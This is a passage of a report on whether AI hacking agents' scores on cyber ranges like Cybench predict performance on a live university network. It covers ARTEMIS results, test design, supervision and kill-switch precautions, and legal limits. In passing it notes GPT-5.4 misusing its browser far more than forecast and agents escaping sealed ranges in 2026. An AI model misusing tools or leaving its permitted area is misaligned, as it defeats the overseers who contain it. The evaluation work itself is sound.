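The first two systems use the same model with different scaffolds. They scored nearly the same on Cybench, and Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as many points as the other system. Each Cybench challenge is short and involves a single target, so an agent gains little from planning, taking notes and following several leads at once. Those abilities made a large difference on a network with thousands of machines. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only with the simpler scaffold, or only on Cybench, would have underestimated the model.

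Of the other two systems, GPT-5 did better on Cybench and Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the live network. This reversal may be luck, since there was only one run each. It would take many more runs to show that Cybench ranks models wrongly.

The agents' blind spots also affect how far a range score can be trusted. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a system they controlled through a graphical screen, but ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical programs and missed it. Most cyber ranges for AI agents rely on the command line, where this difficulty would never arise, so their scores may overstate how well agents would do on networks where attackers need to click through menus. By contrast, the professionals gave up on an old server whose web page would not open in a modern browser, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

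ARTEMIS also got a second try at four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. With enough hints, it found each at least once, so its main problem was choosing where to look. This matches the AgentCyberRange results, where hints about the location and type of flaws roughly doubled the best system's success on web applications.

The study cannot show how well scores on cyber ranges predict attacks on real networks, because nobody ran ARTEMIS on a range that resembled the university. It also doesn't show how an agent would fare against a working security team, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short, since most professional tests last one or two weeks. The models are also more than a year old. Later models come close to a perfect score on Cybench, with Claude Opus 4.6 solving 93% of it on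 the first attempt, according to figures that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite.

### What a sound transfer test needs

These studies suggest that, to tell how well a result from a test environment holds elsewhere, evaluators would need to run the same agent in both places, with the same model, scaffold, instructions and budget. They would also need to give it matched tasks and measure the outcomes in the same way.

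Keeping the agent the same is difficult. Saika and colleagues had to add translation software before their attacker could work in a second simulator, so they tested the attacker and the translator together there. With language models, changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the model, as the results for GPT-5 show. The safeguards also differ, because the public gets the model with its cyber classifiers switched on.

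When two environments set different tasks, a difference in scores may come from the tasks rather than from realism. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran their attacker without a defender, it captured 41% of the flags in the open-source ranges but took over every network in the more realistic professional exercises. This doesn't show that realism makes attacks easier, because the networks were different and the attacker had a time limit only in the open-source ranges.

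Measuring outcomes is easy in a range, where the builders know which weaknesses they planted. On a live network, nobody has a complete list. The ten professionals at the university found 49 weaknesses, most of them found by only one or two people each, so there were probably many more that nobody found. Researchers can count the weaknesses an agent discovered but can't calculate what share of the total they were.

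A comparison also needs a baseline. The Swedish researchers ran their attacker without a defender and learned that it was broken. METR showed its reviewers human work and learned how inconsistent the reviewers were. Without these checks, both teams would have attributed their results to the wrong cause.

| Comparison | Same agent | Matched tasks | Outcome measured in both places | More realistic setting |
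|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2026 | Yes, the same solutions | Yes | Yes | Maintainers reviewing old problems |
| *NASimEmu* | Yes | Yes | Described without success rates | Emulated network |
| Saika and colleagues | With translation software | Roughly | Yes | Another simulator |
| The Swedish defenders | Trained in the same way | A model of the same network | Yes, in separate papers | Emulated network |
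| Lin and colleagues | Yes, for three systems | No | Yes, with different scores | Live university network |

None of these studies gave one hacking agent the same tasks in a range and on a live network. METR's study comes closest to a sound test, but it checks only the grading, not the environment. OpenAI did compare a simulation with real use of the same model, using its forecast, described earlier, of how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser. The forecast was about 20 times too low. OpenAI could make that comparison because it has records of what its released models do and because the behaviour was harmless enough to let happen, which would not be true of a model breaking into hospitals.

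### Why ethics and law keep such tests rare

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so researchers need the owner's consent. The university in Lin and colleagues' study had a policy that protects people who look for security weaknesses within set limits. But an owner can consent only for its own systems. The researchers therefore had to exclude outside suppliers and cloud providers, through which many real attacks pass. They also excluded phishing because the recipients had not agreed to take part.

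To protect the network, a researcher watched every agent continuously and could end its program, shut down its machine, or cut its connection. A member of the university's IT staff watched the network at the same time. No agent left the permitted area, a better record than several sealed ranges had in 2026. But each precaution also made the test less like a real attack, in which a criminal would not avoid causing an outage and the company's staff would not let suspicious activity continue.

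Repeating such a test is even harder. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time in a range and 40% of the time on a matching live network. With ten runs in each place, the margin of error on the difference would be about 43 percentage points, so the result would be consistent with no difference. With 100 runs in each place, it would be about 14 points, which is small enough to detect the difference. But 100 runs of ten hours each on a live network would require 1,000 hours of constant supervision. The later runs would also face a different network, because an owner who learns of a serious weakness has to fix it. Before the study came out, the university had fixed everything the participants reported.

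Real attacks provide some evidence without an experiment. During the 2026 tests, AI agents breached real systems with real defences, which suggests that tests can understate what agents can do. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about criminals, who were already using AI successfully when leading models scored around 50% or less on several security benchmarks. But such cases come to light because an attack succeeded. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, so there is no real-world success rate to compare with a score from a range.

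Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of such environments that other researchers can run. An agent could attack a copy of the university's network hundreds of times without disturbing anyone, and a few supervised runs on the original would show whether the copy lacked anything important. The copy would have to preserve the weaknesses the university has since fixed and be kept away from the real network, because it would show in detail how that network is arranged.
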